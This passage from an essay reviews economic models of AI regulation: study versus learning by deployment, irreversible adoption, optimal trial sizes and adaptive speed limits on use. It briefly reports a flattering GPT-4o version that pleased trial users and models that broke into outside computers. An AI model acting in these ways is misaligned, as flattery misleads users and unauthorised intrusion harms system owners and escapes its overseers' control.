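| Use, reversible | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.43 |
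| Use, irreversible | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Study, irreversible | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Study and use, irreversible | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.23 |

At µ = 0.3, the government would never adopt AI without a study. If researchers find no harm, the government's belief that AI is harmful falls to about 18 per cent, and it can adopt AI in the second period. At µ = 0.2, combining a study with a limited trial is worth more than doing either alone, and the study roughly halves the best size for the trial.

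In this model, deployment can fully replace study, but only if adoption is reversible and use is certain to reveal the harm. Full adoption then reveals every harm in time to stop.

Gans thinks laboratory learning works best when a product behaves the same way there as in the world, as drugs and building materials often do. He is more doubtful about using it for technologies that change people's behaviour. Chatbots might discourage pupils at first but later give them new ways to learn, and a short study would miss the second effect. This is a reasonable worry, though the Turkish school experiment found a loss of learning after only four lessons.

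Spending on protection also reduces the value of learning whether AI will cause damage. If better fraud defences cut d from 4 to 2, a government with µ = 0.3 would want to adopt AI even without learning. With reversible adoption, learning would then add 0.27 to the expected value, compared with 0.43 when d was 4.

### Waiting while the technology grows

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach more cautious conclusions. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors already using it will be unable to switch back.

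Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risk only as time passes. If a disaster is coming and has not yet begun, it has the same chance of beginning each year, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes society more confident that it is safe. In their numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

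A sector should switch to the technology when its extra output for the year exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster begins that year, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the total cost of being stuck. Sectors where the technology could do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

In the example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, society discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, and half of the sectors using the new technology when a disaster happens cannot stop using it. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The last sector should switch to the new technology after about 40 years if that technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

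Faster growth in a new technology can justify waiting longer to adopt it, because it raises the expected loss from getting stuck in a disaster. Consider a sector in which the damage would be twice its output. In the first year, the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent and the chance of getting stuck in one is 0.5 per cent. Getting stuck would cost about 121 years of current output under the slower growth rate and about 550 years under the faster one, so the expected losses are about 0.6 and 2.75 years of output. By the same calculation, the sector should switch in about year 29 under slow growth and year 38 under fast growth, although by then the faster-growing technology would produce nearly twice as much as the old one.

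Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. They assume that misusing a more capable technology does more damage, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important, so a permanent loss matters much more than a few years' delay.

The second reason has a large effect in the example partly because the growth rate of 3.8 per cent is so close to the discount rate of 4 per cent. If growth exceeded the discount rate, the value of the future would be infinite and the calculation would no longer work. The 40- and 60-year figures are therefore better treated as an illustration than as advice about AI.

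The result also depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the same is true if the damage does not increase with the technology's capability. They argue that many of AI's dangers increase with capability. This is plausible for hacking, but less obviously true for pupils using chatbots to do their homework.

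In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and they compare this policy to the EU's list of high-risk uses.

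Their example of irreversible adoption is chatbots in secondary schools, although the bans of 2026 suggest that schools can partly reverse it.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might help society learn, and leave such experiments to future work. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also calls for more small-scale experiments, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. But his formal model offers little support for very small experiments, because a trial on 1 per cent of society has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing a harm.

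### A trial followed by a decision

Small trials are more useful in the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can give its product to a limited group in the first period, then release it to everyone or withdraw it. If κ testers are enough to settle how harmful the product is, a trial with n testers settles it with probability (n/κ)<sup>α</sup>, where α is less than 1. The first testers therefore add more to that probability than later ones. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of settling the question, and one with 2,500 has a 50 per cent chance.

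Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, bear little of the harm themselves, and keep their true beliefs private. In their model, if society expects a product to do more good than harm, everyone should get it immediately. Otherwise, the best trial size balances the value of the information against the harm from each extra tester.

Suppose a clear answer is worth 10,000 times the expected net harm from one tester. With κ and α as before, the best trial has 2,500 testers. A developer that expects half as much harm would think the answer worth 20,000 times the net harm from one tester, and would want all 10,000 testers.

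Economists usually propose taxing harmful activities. A developer that had to pay for any harm afterwards would still release too widely, because it would expect the bill to be smaller than society does. A tax set in advance could stop a harmful release in the second period, but it could not reliably produce a trial of the right size in the first, because an optimistic developer would run a larger trial than a pessimistic one facing the same tax per user. The government could adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic so that they pay less.

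Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator limit the trial to 2,500 people, whatever the developer believes, and use the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome. It also works when a developer would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it caused, and when users overlook the harm to themselves, as the Turkish pupils did.

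Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, instead finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work well when developers know more than regulators about the risks, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. Courts may struggle with AI because harms are often hard to trace to one developer's model.

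Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman on AI's risks: "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Their model partly supports him, because testers provide information that nobody had before, but in the model a regulator decides what happens next. They also cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited trial, although Anthropic designed it mainly to give defenders time.

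They conclude that a trial has no value if the developer cannot reverse the release. This is because they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so information from the trial has no value. In Gans's model, an irreversible trial can still be worthwhile because the government can protect everyone who has not yet adopted the technology. The stricter conclusion fits an open-weight release, which reaches everyone at once, better than a product that a company sells to one group of customers at a time.

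### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and evidence about which can come from greater use, the passage of time, or the two together. This allows for a side effect that appears only after many people have used the technology for years, as with asbestos.

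The company may know more than the regulator. It is also at least as keen as society to expand, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned or how keen it is, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result.

The solution is for the regulator to cap use in each period at the level it would choose itself on the evidence it has. For example, a regulator might let a company serve one million people in January and two million in February. It could then raise the limit to five million in March if the February evidence was good, or keep it at two million if the evidence was bad. The company can expand freely below the cap without paying a tax.

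A company that knows no more than the regulator will expand to the cap, which gives society the result the regulator would have chosen. If it stops below the cap, it has probably seen bad news or thinks more may be coming. Since the company is keener to expand than society is, anything that makes it hesitate should worry society even more. The regulator therefore never does worse, on average, by letting the company go more slowly. A tax below the cap could undermine this reasoning, because the company might stop to avoid the tax rather than because of actual or expected bad news.

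Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the number of possible levels of use is finite, this is the only such rule a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A company therefore gains nothing by delaying in the hope of a better deal.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a society that uses the delay to make the technology safer, for instance by writing laws or developing defences. This makes waiting more valuable, but a cap on use is still the best rule. They assume that making the technology safer gets no easier, and may get harder, as use grows.

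The weakest assumption is that a company never gains from expanding a harmful technology. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o pleased users in its trial, and a company could profit from such a product for some time. If so, the regulator could learn little from the company's willingness to keep expanding it, and the protection would depend entirely on the regulator having set the cap correctly. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be, who should choose it or how to enforce it.

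### Noticing a harm and stopping it

The case for learning by doing depends heavily on people noticing harm in time and then acting. Let r be the chance that, if AI is harmful, full adoption reveals this and somebody stops it before the second period. In Gans's worked example, r is 1. With his payoffs, µ = 0.3 and reversible adoption, the value of full adoption is 0.81r − 0.38, so the government should not adopt AI at all if r is below about 0.47.

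This result is the same whether nobody notices the harm or somebody notices and does nothing. British officials ignored warnings about asbestos for decades, and OpenAI was slow to count the distressed users in its own records. By contrast, the government in Gans's model learns of a harm and stops it between one period and the next.

Slow harms also distort the beliefs that guide the decision. In Gans's model, if the government allows full adoption and no harm appears in the first period, it becomes certain that AI is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, five years without a disaster would reduce the estimated probability of one from 20 to about 16 per cent. If the harm took as long to appear as the diseases caused by asbestos, that estimate should hardly change in five years. Somebody also has to supply the initial probability of harm and the estimate of the damage that the models start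 from.

Another difficulty is that AI keeps changing. All four models assume that a technology has a fixed potential for harm that experience gradually reveals, although Koh and Sanguanmoo allow repairs to make a bad technology good. But a year without incidents from a weak AI system may reveal little about the risks of a stronger one, as METR suggested in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 call for a pause in AI training premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Companies later disclosed that models had broken into outside computers, and AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn. These events show how quickly a judgement based on an absence of harm can become outdated, though they do not prove that a pause was right in 2023.

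### When a rival releases first

In each model, a single government or regulator can control how widely people use the technology, but real developers have rivals, including some in other countries.

In the earlier case where adoption is irreversible, µ is 0.2 and study can find half of all harms, waiting is worth 0.45 to society and full adoption 0.38. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival will release the same technology to everyone in the first period anyway, the value of waiting falls to 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.38, or about 0.40. Waiting is then only slightly better for society than releasing the technology, and the developer would probably lose customers to the rival by waiting.

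The calculation would change if the rival's version were more dangerous. Releasing a safer product first might reduce total harm by drawing users away from the dangerous one. But it might also make the rival hurry, and none of the four models includes such a race.

Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they study regulation in one country, and they call international cooperation essential when harms cross borders. A speed limit set by one country has the same weakness, since an American cap on Mythos Preview would not have delayed China's GLM-5.3.
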